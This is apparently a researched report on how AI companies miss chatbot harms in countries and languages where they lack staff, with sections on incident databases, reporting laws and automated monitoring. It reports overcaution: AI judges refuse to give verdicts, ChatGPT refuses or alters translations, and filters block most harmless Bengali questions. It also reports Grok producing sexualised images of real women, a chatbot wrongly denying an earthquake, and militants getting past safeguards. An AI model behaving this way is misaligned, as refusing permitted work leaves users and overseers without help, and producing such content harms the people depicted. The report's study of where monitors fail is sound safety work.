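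A cyber law expert in Istanbul told Reuters that the authorities had identified about 50 posts (*Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values*, 2025). According to Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account*, X removed some of them and hid the rest from users in Turkey, and xAI later reversed the filter change. X never carried out a broader order against Grok.

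xAI did not need a Turkish speaker to discover that something was wrong, because Grok was also posting antisemitic comments and praise for Adolf Hitler that week. In a statement about those posts, which appears in Value the Markets' *Musk's AI company scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, xAI said X's millions of users allowed it to identify problems quickly. For a fault that shows up in English, that may be true. The Nigerian complaints suggest that it depends heavily on which users are complaining and how.

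The Turkish court order was an unusually clear signal because it identified particular posts and came from a body that X could not easily ignore, but it was much weaker as evidence of harm. Turkish law punishes such insults with up to four years in prison, and critics say the government often uses its powers over online speech to stifle dissent. A company without somebody who can tell abuse from criticism in Turkish cannot decide which of the 50 posts to remove, so it can only obey every such order or resist every one.

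### Indonesia and Malaysia, January 2026

In late December 2025, users flooded Grok's account with requests to undress women and children in photos. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The figure is based on separate estimates by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

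Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding effective safeguards. X replied on 7 and 9 January. *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (The Star, 2026) quotes the regulator's statement that X's replies "relied primarily on user-initiated reporting mechanisms". The MCMC considered this insufficient because it left the tool's design unchanged, and blocked Grok on 11 January.

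Indonesia had blocked Grok the day before. Its officials had found that Grok lacked effective safeguards against pornographic images based on photos of Indonesian residents, according to Ng and Tarigan's (2026) Associated Press article, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*. When the Associated Press asked xAI for comment, it received an automated email that read, "Legacy Media Lies." A reporter's question can be the first description in clear English that a company receives of harm abroad, and an automated reply gives no sign that anybody read the question.

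Moyo (2026), in *African voices unite against Grok's AI image abuse*, wrote that Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria had "joined" the global backlash by 9 January. But Kenyans had made the same complaint eight months earlier.

On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer let any user edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, DW reported. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X confirmed that the safeguards were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). Besides the two blocks, X faced scrutiny of Grok by authorities in the European Union, India and France, and an investigation by Britain's media regulator that could end in a fine of up to 10% of X's global revenue.

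X's announcement came 11 days after Malaysia's first notice and 253 days after the 404 Media article of May 2025, so the response lag could be either figure. The women in the photos were complaining of the same thing both times, and the May remedy had plainly failed, which supports the longer figure. xAI could argue that it responded to the article when Grok began refusing requests that month, and that the problem in December was new. But restarting the count with each new complaint would make a company look quick even when its earlier remedies had failed.

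### Failures that users could not report

The Grok images and insults were public, and the people they targeted could see them. Most chatbot failures are less visible, and the evidence for them comes mainly from people who searched for it.

Chandran's *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (2026), an analysis for the news site Rest of World, covers users who are poorly served by English-language safety work. A Jordan News summary of it, *The AI Safety Problem That Isn't Getting Enough Attention* (2026), gives examples from research on translation into Tigrinya. Software confused smallpox with syphilis and turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous pesticides". A Tigrinya speaker would find "intravenous pesticides" alarming, but a patient who reads "syphilis" cannot know that the original said "smallpox", so only someone who has both texts and knows both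 languages can report that error.

Some harmful advice looks sensible to the person who gets it. In tests by Respond Crisis Translation, a user who wanted to enrol an undocumented child in school got advice from a model to contact the local authorities. The organisation warned that doing so would lead to detention and deportation.

Other failures appear only over time. Researchers in India tested three types of chatbot with two invented users whose distress grew over seven days, and analysed more than 500 prompted interactions. ThePrint reported that the replies became less safe as the distress deepened, and that some actively helped the user towards harm. A tester who asked one question on the first day would have missed this. *Differences in Safety Risks across Languages in Health-Relevant Queries* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found that the safety of models' answers also varied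 substantially between languages and between kinds of harm.

Whitehead (2026) reports in *Inconsistent AI Chatbot Responses on African Politics Risk Eroding Trust* that governance experts warn that leading chatbots treat sensitive topics inconsistently. A voter who asks one chatbot about an election sees a single answer, which may seem reasonable. Only someone who asks the same question several times, or asks several chatbots, and compares the answers would notice the inconsistency.

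Some users intend to cause harm. In July 2026 a report described how Boko Haram, a terrorist group in West and Central Africa, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, design weapons and hide its activities. Its members had found ways around the models' safeguards. Complaints will hardly ever reveal misuse of this kind, because the attackers have good reason to hide it and their victims cannot know that a chatbot helped.

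### How the public databases collect incidents

Three public databases try to record AI failures worldwide, and all of them depend mostly on the press.

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID) through a web form. Editors review it and group it with other reports of the same event. The database's incidents include near misses and alleged harms. By March 2025 it held 962 incidents, supported by 4,743 reports (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*). Some incidents had a single report and one had 58.

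Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) as of May 2024. The news sites that supplied the most reports all publish in English, led by The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times.

Since 2022 the AIID has accepted reports in 133 languages, including Burmese, Hausa and Tigrinya, and it machine-translates them. McGregor and Varela explain in *Multilingual Incident Reporting* (2022) that they first offered the site itself only in English and Spanish because they had collaborators who could correct mistakes in those languages. Even between these two, the translations were understandable but awkward. As a warning, they show how Google's camera translation turned the title of a book by South Korea's first minister of culture into an obscenity.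 Translation lets an editor read a submitted Hausa article, but somebody who reads Hausa still has to notice it first.

The OECD's monitor has no such bottleneck, because software gathers news articles and groups those about the same event, so it is much larger. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the three databases and removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The OECD monitor supplied 6,129 of them and the other two databases 2,872. The researchers first had to screen the OECD's records, since many of the articles describe hazards rather than incidents.

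The third database, AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC), also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. It defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", so a harm that stays in a private chat falls outside its scope until somebody publicises it.

### Why the counts measure reporting more than harm

*Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) reports that African countries accounted for an average of about 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD monitor between February 2020 and July 2026, and about 4.2% of those in the AIID. More than 1.5 billion people live in Africa, nearly a fifth of the world's population. They use AI less than Americans or Europeans do, which must account for some of the difference between Africa's share of incidents and its share of population.

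Africa's share of incidents is three times as large in one database as in the other. This gap is harder to explain by differences in AI use, because both databases cover the same continent over the same period. Differences in definition may contribute, as may the AIID's practice of scanning African news sources and fact-checking services, which Iradukunda describes. If where editors look can triple a continent's share, that share is a poor measure of how much harm occurs there.

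Most of the recorded African cases are deepfakes, scams and other harms that spread through public information. Iradukunda suspects that diffuse harms and harms inside institutions go unreported more often. Fact-checkers see a deepfake of a politician within hours but may never learn of a hospital's faulty triage software.

Agarwal and Nene counted AIAAIC's records by country in May 2024, and the counts vary greatly between countries. The last column shows each count divided by the country's approximate 2024 population.

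| Country | Incidents | Share of all 905 | Incidents per 100 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 424 | 46.9% | 125 |
| United Kingdom | 59 | 6.5% | 86 |
| Canada | 18 | 2.0% | 44 |
| China | 53 | 5.9% | 4 |
| India | 21 | 2.3% | 1.4 |

The United States, the United Kingdom and China together account for almost 60% of the recorded incidents. Per person, the United States has nearly 90 times as many as India. Indians used AI less in those years, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Part of it arises because AIAAIC's country field can refer to either where an incident originated or where it had most effect, so a failure of an American product that harmed people in India could appear under the United States.

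Companies rarely acknowledge AI incidents publicly. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The company reported the incident in its filings in only 33 cases (1.7%), though filings are written for investors and a company may have admitted a failure elsewhere. Richards and colleagues used a broader measure, counting any public acknowledgement by the developer or deployer. The AIID's editors have recorded these since early 2023, and only 5.8% of new incidents had one. Tentative evidence suggested that organisations received fuller responses than individual users did.

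The databases are also a poor guide to how quickly harms come to light. Of the 1,901 incidents, 865 (45%) had no recorded date for when the harm began, only the date under which a database listed the incident, so nobody can calculate how long detection took.

### What a company can still learn from the databases

A single entry can be valuable even when the totals are not. Many companies sell the same model in most of the world, so a failure in one country is evidence that it can happen in others. Iradukunda gives the example of safeguards that fail in African languages. Speakers of those languages live on other continents too, and anyone who learns of the weakness can exploit it.

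A company can learn from failures in other companies' products. In May 2025 any company with an image editor could have read about Grok in Kenya and tried the same requests on its own product, in English and every other language it supported, in an afternoon. Doing this routinely requires someone to search the incident databases regularly for competitors' products as well as the company's own, and to turn each foreign case into a test.

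The absence of recorded incidents in a country can also be informative if the country has enough users. Suppose the databases hold 120 incidents involving a company's chatbot, and none from a country with 5% of its users. If incidents were equally likely to occur and be recorded for every user, the chance of finding none from that country would be 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.2%. Either people there are unusually safe or their harms are going unrecorded, and the company should find out which. For a country with 1% of users, the chance is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%, so the lack of recorded incidents is very weak evidence of either. Most countries where a company has no staff probably have a share of users closer to 1% than 5%.

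OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the articles in its monitor into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some themes' shares are falling as others grow. The share of health incidents could fall only because journalists wrote more about deepfakes, so the decline alone would not show a company that its health answers had improved.

### Legal duties to report incidents

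A legal duty to report could fill some of these gaps, because it does not depend on a journalist's interest. But existing duties cover only a small part of the harm a chatbot can do abroad.

| Duty | What a company must report | To whom | Does it cover harm elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Authorities of the EU country where the incident occurred | No |
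| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | The article sets no limit by place |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Yes, but only for extreme cases |
| US securities law | Risks that matter to investors | The public | Yes, if investors would care |

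The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by much the same harms as the OECD's definition of an AI incident, but sets a higher threshold. Harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and disruption of critical infrastructure must be serious and irreversible. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report such an incident, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, so a general chatbot is usually not covered. The Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, on which the reporting duty largely depends.

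Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to tell the German authorities if the system harms a Kurdish speaker in Berlin, but it does not apply if the same system harms a Kurdish speaker in Iraq. Even the Berlin case may not become public, because the reports go only to authorities, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must involve a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but the victims need not be in California. Critical safety incidents also include deaths and injuries after someone steals a model's weights or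 the developer loses control of the model. If a model gave wrong medical advice in Hausa to one patient after another, this would not qualify, however many patients there were, unless the cases counted as a single incident.

US securities law has no geographical limit either, but its purpose is to protect investors. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Allmendinger and colleagues found no mention of that type of risk in the filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, before or after the changes. In half of the 1,901 incidents they studied, the company disclosed the type of risk involved neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, which can lead to recalls and lawsuits, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

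Many of the markets where companies lack staff have no general duty to report AI incidents. India's laws on telecommunications, cybersecurity and personal data require reports of attacks and data breaches, but not of AI systems that are biased or perform badly. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, propose closing part of this gap by requiring telecom operators to report high-risk AI failures, such as a spam filter that blocks legitimate messages, to an existing government body. The proposal covers systems inside India's networks, so it would not require a foreign company to report that its chatbot gave an Indian user bad advice, or to report harm in another country.

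Iradukunda calls on African governments to set up national monitoring and share their findings with foreign AI safety institutes and the EU's AI Office. This would send information across borders in a way that existing laws do not, but it is so far only a recommendation. In 2025, Nigeria's government technology agency was working on an online harms bill, which local groups wanted to cover abuse with AI tools. Meanwhile, the agency told victims to complain by email, which helps only those who know that AI was involved and where to write.

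The reporting deadlines in Article 73 and SB 53 also start only when the company knows of the incident. They can make officials learn of an incident sooner after the company does, but they don't directly shorten the detection lag. The EU requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, which makes deliberate ignorance harder. But if a company offers an ordinary chatbot in a country where it has no staff and hears of no harm, it usually has nothing to report.

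## Automated monitoring in languages the company's staff do not read

A company that hasn't heard of any harm in a country can still use software to search its chatbot's logs for it, in any language. But the software works less well in low-resource languages because there is less data in them. The same shortage weakens the chatbot's safeguards, so conversations in these languages are often the ones that most need checking.

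Suppose a user in Lagos types, "Abeg write WhatsApp message for our street. Make all aboki for this market pack go before Friday." This is Nigerian Pidgin for "Please write a WhatsApp message for our street. All the *aboki* in this market must pack up and go before Friday." In northern Nigeria *aboki* means "friend", but in the south it can be an insult. This user means traders from the north. The chatbot writes a cheerful notice, and the user thanks it.

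### The six steps of a monitoring system

Companies leave out some of these steps or change their order. The last column shows how the message from Lagos could pass through all six undetected.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | The Lagos message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language identification | The raw text | A language label | Labelled as English |
| Translation (optional) | The text and its label | An English version | *Aboki* becomes "friends" or stays as it is |
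| Harm classifier | The original or the translation | A score, often with a category | Scores low, as it contains no slur the classifier knows |
| AI judge | The conversation and the company's rules | A verdict with reasons | Judged to be a notice about a market closing |
| Clustering | Short summaries of many conversations | Groups of similar cases, with titles | Joins thousands of requests for announcements |
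| Human review | Flagged cases and suspicious groups | A decision | Nobody sees it |

If each step receives only what the previous step passed on, the misses accumulate. For example, if a classifier flags 60% of harmful messages and the judge confirms 80% of those, reviewers see 48% of the harmful messages and cannot catch the rest.

### Identifying the language

The language label determines which word list, translation system and reviewer a message gets, so a wrong label affects every later step. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) presents datasets of hate speech and abuse built from tweets in 15 African languages. It reports that existing language identification tools are often inaccurate on social media posts in these languages, because people mix languages and write some of them in more than one script. The researchers trained their own tool but still had to ask annotators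 to mark any tweet in the wrong language.

A user's location is a poor guide to their language, since people in the same city speak many languages. Pidgin is especially easy to mislabel because it takes most of its vocabulary from English. If the software counts Pidgin messages as English, the company will also underestimate how many of its users write in Pidgin and see less reason to hire someone who reads it.

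Romanised text causes a different failure. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems on hateful and harmless sentences in eleven languages. The simplest system, a list of offensive words, matched none of the Hindi sentences because they were written in Latin letters and the list's Hindi entries were in the Devanagari script.

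### Translating first or classifying the original

Translation into English appeals to a company without local staff because the company then needs only one good classifier and its employees can read the result. In their survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, Fesaghandis and Maity (2026) consider translation a potentially good strategy but warn that it can lose social and cultural context.

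*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026) allows a partial comparison. It tested classifiers and general-purpose models on about 1,000 prompts in each of ten African languages, half harmful and half harmless. The prompts concern local situations. In one Swahili pair, the harmless prompt asks how to register a charity in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the harmful one asks for a fraudulent email in the name of the UN refugee agency. An AI model wrote the prompts in English, Google's software translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations.

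Most systems did better on the English versions. One model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, did about 15 points worse in the African languages. The exception was a small model with extra training in African languages, which did slightly better in those languages than in English. But the English text was the original, so the test shows what a classifier could do with a perfect translation. A real translation would contain errors, so the benefit would be smaller.

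*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026), a review of 27 safety benchmarks and ten tests of general ability, describes what happened when the developers of one benchmark tried to translate it with ChatGPT. The model refused to translate some unsafe content and altered other passages. A monitor that translates with such a model would lose or soften the messages it was meant to detect. Another team began with errors in 71% of its Bengali translations and reduced the rate to 12% by having AI models and people revise them. Translation into English is usually easier than translation into Bengali, but no company could have people revise millions of chats.

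Coded language can evade both methods. A translator that turns *aboki* into "friends" removes the insult, and one that leaves the word untranslated passes it to an English classifier that was probably never trained on it. A reader who understands the original text can at least still find the insult there.

A company can also classify both versions and flag a message if either result is positive. Suppose each method misses 40% of harmful messages and flags 20% of harmless ones. If their errors were independent, the combination would miss 16% of harmful messages (0.4 × 0.4) but flag 36% of harmless ones (1 − 0.8²). In practice, both methods make mistakes on words like *aboki*, so the gain would be smaller. The company could use the two results more efficiently by sending cases where they disagree to someone who reads the language.

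The choice matters less with strong general-purpose models. In the AfriGuard test, the commercial models made far fewer errors of both kinds in African languages than the specialised classifiers did. The commercial models cost more to run, so companies often use a cheap classifier to select what is sent to them.

### Hate speech in African languages

Researchers often summarise a classifier's performance with its F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

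F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score is high only if both are high. A classifier with 90% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%.

Muhammad and colleagues asked native speakers to label each tweet as hateful, abusive or neither. They then compared a specialised classifier trained on thousands of labelled tweets in all 15 languages with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was given 20 labelled examples. The table gives F1 scores for recognising hateful tweets in eight of the languages.

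| Language | Specialised classifier | GPT-4o with 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 91% | 75% |
| Swahili | 88% | 80% |
| Tigrinya | 85% | 64% |
| Amharic | 78% | 68% |
| Hausa | 73% | 41% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 49% | 57% |
| Somali | 33% | 45% |
| Yoruba | 12% | 53% |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better, so the differences between languages are more informative than the scores themselves. Hausa has more than twice as many speakers as Igbo, but GPT-4o was far worse at recognising hate in Hausa. A company therefore cannot infer how well its monitoring works in a language from the number of people who speak it. The specialised classifier probably failed in Yoruba because the dataset contained only 150 hateful Yoruba tweets.

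Keyword searches were unreliable too. When the researchers searched for Hausa tweets containing supposedly hateful or abusive words, most of the results were harmless, because many of the words, such as *aboki*, have innocent meanings in some regions.

With no examples, GPT-4o's average score across the three labels and all the languages was about 62%. Adding 20 labelled examples raised the average to about 71% and the Zulu score from 54% to 71%. A fluent speaker could label 20 messages in an hour, but the company would have to find a speaker of each language.

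### Safety classifiers for chatbots

Guard models are classifiers that screen chatbot prompts and responses for harm. Azime and colleagues found that nearly half of the guard models they tested had F1 scores of 53.1% or less in the African languages. Half the prompts were harmful, so random guessing would score about 50%. Llama Guard and WildGuard, two widely used guard models, mostly erred by missing harm, while the others mostly erred by flagging harmless prompts. The best open model, which had extra training in African languages, reached an F1 score of 90.6%.

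Classifiers often assign a category as well as a score, and assigning the category was much harder. With ten categories to choose from, even the best commercial models averaged only about 54% in African languages, and most guard models did far worse. Every model did poorly on "systemic risks", such as sabotage of infrastructure, and on manipulation that is unethical but not necessarily illegal. If a company uses the category to assign cases to teams, many cases will go to the wrong team.

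A classifier cannot assign a category that its developers left out. Mustafa and Wu cite an Indonesian benchmark with categories for regional separatism and distortions of Pancasila, the country's founding philosophy. Widely used Western category lists have neither. A message that an Indonesian would recognise as political incitement may therefore fit no category, or only a vague one.

Azime and colleagues trained a small classifier on their own data, and it performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size. The training data included thousands of prompts that native speakers had labelled or corrected, so most of the cost of such a classifier comes from finding and paying these speakers.

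### Over-flagging and misses together

Sabadin and colleagues measured both kinds of error on the same systems. The harmful test sentences expressed hatred without slurs or swear words, and the harmless ones resembled hate speech, for instance by quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. The table gives results for two current guard models in six of the eleven languages.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
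|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% |
| Polish | 31% | 19% | 64% | 3% |
| Mandarin | 23% | 24% | 61% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi (romanised) | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both models flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in the other languages because they were worse at interpreting Hindi. Their over-flagging rates alone would therefore give the false impression that they treated Hindi speakers best. A low rate of flags from a distant market is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean that little harm occurs there or that the classifier misses it.

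Larger models did not solve the problem. Sabadin and colleagues also measured how often each system ranked a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, which would happen half the time by chance. The average across nine of the languages rose from 65% for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 81% for the larger one. In Arabic it rose only from 55% to 59%, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 54%. Native speakers who labelled the same sentences reached 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi on a comparable measure, so people could usually tell the hateful sentences from the harmless ones. A company that upgrades its classifier may therefore see the average improve but gain almost nothing in the languages it was most worried about.

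The test is limited because its sentences came from templates and the guard models are designed mainly to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech of this kind. All three researchers have ties to a company that sells detection software, though they tested none of its products. None of the eleven languages is low-resource, which suggests that results could be worse for languages that are.

Over-flagging does more harm in a market where the company has no staff than in its home market. Employees notice within days if a classifier wrongly flags half of the harmless messages in English, but if it does so in Amharic, the queue fills with messages that none of them can read. The company can shorten the queue by raising the score at which the system flags a message, but the system then misses more harmful messages. If the system blocks messages automatically, users find that the chatbot will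 not answer them. Mustafa and Wu report that in one test, filters that treat unusual text as a likely attack blocked 87% of harmless questions in Bengali and 98% of those that mixed languages.

Mustafa and Wu also show why companies can easily overlook these problems. Of the 27 safety benchmarks they reviewed, only five systematically measured the flagging or refusal of harmless text, and seven did not address it. Eighteen made no allowance for dialect or code-mixing. These ratings involve some judgement, and a second rater who scored 12 of the benchmarks and tests gave exactly the same rating only about half the time. The performance figures Mustafa and Wu collected vary too much for an average to be meaningful. In a test built for Singapore, WildGuard had an F1 of 79% in Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 2% in Tamil. Amazon's commercial filter scored 67% in Singlish and less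 than 1% in Chinese, which has more digital text than almost any other language.

Hate-speech classifiers can work well even in languages with very little digital text. In a comparison covering four languages, the best result was in Bodo, one such language from north-east India. The best Bodo system had an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best English one. Labellers had also agreed with each other more often on the Bodo data than on the English data.

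### AI judges and human reviewers

An AI judge can consider a whole conversation and explain its verdict, but it may refuse to give one. Azime and colleagues used three commercial models to judge other models' answers. The table shows how often each returned no verdict when the user's prompt was harmful, after up to three retries.

| Judge | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% |
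| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63% | 71% |

The judges' safeguards caused many of these failures, because a request to assess dangerous text looks much like a dangerous request. A monitoring system that used Gemini and recorded every missing verdict as "no problem found" would lose over a third of the harmful African-language cases but only a twentieth of the English ones. A company can avoid this with little effort by counting missing verdicts for each language and treating them as unresolved. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always gave a verdict, and native speakers who checked samples in three of the languages usually agreed with it.

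Judges also have to distinguish a refusal from a useless reply. Azime and colleagues found many African-language answers that failed to help with a harmful request only because they were garbled, incomplete or off topic. A system that counts every unhelpful reply as a refusal will rate a model as safe because it writes Yoruba poorly. When the model becomes more fluent, it may start giving the harmful answers it was previously unable to write.

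Human reviewers see only what the automated monitoring passes on to them. If they read only an English translation, any mistakes in it carry over into their review. Muhammad and colleagues advise having native or near-native speakers check hate-speech classifiers, and advise against using models built on their own data to remove posts automatically.

Native speakers also disagree among themselves, as the two graders of the Hausa medical answers did. The annotators of the African tweets had an agreement score (kappa) of 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and Zulu but only 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya. Of the supposedly harmless French sentences that Sabadin and colleagues used, annotators had labelled 55% hateful. Relying on one reviewer per language is therefore risky. A reviewer from Kano, in northern Nigeria, might well read the Lagos message as a friendly notice, as the classifier did.

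### Searching for harms that nobody listed

Classifiers and judges flag what the company has set them to detect. In 2025 The New York Times reported that OpenAI's investigators had been looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence campaigns, but had not been searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Such distress was not rare. OpenAI later reported that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Many of these people wrote in English, and the company had the technical means to find them.

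A company's list of things to search for is likely to have more gaps in a country where it has no staff, because nobody at the company knows the local scams, feuds and rumours. Two methods are meant to work without such a list.

Anthropic's tool Clio groups conversations by subject and lets an analyst look for anything unexpected. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

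1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out private details. The tool also records facts such as the language.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are similar.
3. A model reads a sample from each group and gives the group a title and a description.
4. The tool arranges the groups into broader categories, which an analyst can explore on a map and colour by language or by how concerning the conversations are.

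Anthropic estimated in 2024 that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost about $49, so expense is no reason to leave out small languages.

To measure accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic overall, and more than 92% in every language. On a second set of conversations about worrying subjects, such as illegal drug manufacture, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to the model's tendency to avoid such material and partly to overlap between the topics.

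These figures are encouraging, but they measure sorting by topic, which is easier than detecting harm. A tool can correctly sort a Hausa conversation under children's medicine without noticing that the dose was wrong. The conversations were also artificial. Claude presumably wrote them in the standard form of each language, while real users misspell words, mix languages and use slang. Tamkin and colleagues also checked 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% of the summaries accurate, but they did not break that figure down by language.

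Clio found a network of automated accounts that were generating text to manipulate search engines, a pattern that no single conversation revealed, and Anthropic banned them. Researchers also used Clio to check Anthropic's classifiers, by comparing how often they flagged each group of conversations with how concerning a model judged that group to be. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged requests for help with job applications. The same comparison, made for each language, could show a company where its classifiers miss harmful content, provided that the judging model doesn't miss it too.

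An analyst still has to choose which conversations Clio examines. Before the November 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude select conversations about American politics, then used Clio to look for unexpected problems among them. The same method would work for an election in Malawi, but only if someone at the company knew the election was coming.

### Conversations in which the user's mood worsens

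*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user became more upset, frustrated or discouraged. The judges then consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, quote their evidence and rate the severity from 0 to 7. Finally, models group the cases to reveal patterns.

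In one case, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake and, when the user objected, said several times that there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the area. The judge could flag this without local knowledge because the user disputed the answer and ChatGPT's sources were visibly out of date. That makes the method attractive for markets where a company has no staff, since the user is often the only person in the conversation who knows the facts.

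Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. This is a useful signal, but it leaves most breaches elsewhere unless mood worsens very often. If *p* is the share of conversations in which it worsens, those conversations contain this share of all conversations with breaches:

share of breaches = 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*)

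If the mood is worse at the end than at the start in 10% of conversations, a company that examined only those would miss at least 82% of the conversations with breaches.

Sheahan compared OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 as judges on a test set of real and staged conversations that human experts had labelled. Each newer model found more of the real problems while avoiding false alarms, and its severity ratings were closer to the experts'. Models newer than GPT-5 should do better still. The test conversations were in several languages, but Sheahan gives no results by language, so it is not known whether the gains extend to Hausa or romanised Hindi.

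### What both methods would miss in an unstaffed market

Many people who receive bad advice don't get upset because they don't know it is bad. A refugee whom a chatbot sends to the embassy of the government she fled may thank it and close the app. OpenAI's method would miss this because it depends on a reaction within the conversation. Clio does not, but its summary of her request would be something like "request for advice on documents", which is accurate but does not show the harm. An analyst would have to use Clio to summarize something else, such as what the chatbot recommended, and then know why that recommendation was dangerous.

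An automated judge may not recognise that a user is dissatisfied. People differ in how directly they complain, and speakers of some languages signal annoyance by changing pronouns or using an unusually formal phrase. A judge trained mainly on English may mistake a cold but polite farewell for gratitude, or bluntness that is ordinary in another language for anger. A company could test for these errors by asking native speakers to rate the mood of a few hundred conversations and comparing their ratings with the judge's.

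These analyses leave out some conversations. OpenAI's method covers only users whose settings allow the company to use their data to improve its models. Clio's published results cover individual users of Anthropic's own app, but not business customers or people who use the model through other companies' software. Anthropic also examines some of that software traffic for safety investigations, but not the accounts of certain organisations whose data it has agreed not to keep. If most people in a country use a model through local companies' apps, the developer may therefore have detailed information only about the minority who do not.

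Harm to third parties is the hardest to see, because the injured person is not in the conversation. Sheahan describes a user who asked ChatGPT to polish a message begging another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. A judge flagged the case only because it mistook the pleas in the draft for the user's own distress, and Sheahan calls the detection "a fortunate catch". The user in Lagos was pleased with his notice, so his mood would not reveal the risk to the traders. Clio would be more likely to detect the problem if dozens of people asked for similar notices in the same week, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is of no use for finding a single extreme case.

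### Privacy limits on reading conversations

Chatbot users confide things they would not post in public, so companies restrict who can read their conversations, which also limits what monitoring can find. Clio normally discards any group with too few conversations or users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can be extracted from Clio's output, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. Suppose that a sample of a million conversations contains 1,000 in Pidgin, 30 of which concern threats against northern traders. At that threshold, Clio would discard these 30 if they formed their own group. If they joined a larger group of English announcements, the group's title would probably describe the announcements.

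The models that write and check Clio's summaries also remove details that could identify a person, an organisation or a small community, such as a village of 100 people. This protects users, but local politics consists largely of such details. Tamkin and colleagues accept that the rules may hide some discussions of public figures and organisations. As they described it in 2024, Clio did not support analysis by geography, so an analyst could compare conversations in French and Japanese but could not separate French speakers in Senegal from those in France.

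When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and can trace results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised employees may see these results or read the conversations behind them. If none of them knows the language, the company has to rely on machine translation or show the conversation to an outsider, who may live in the same town as the user or be vulnerable to government pressure.

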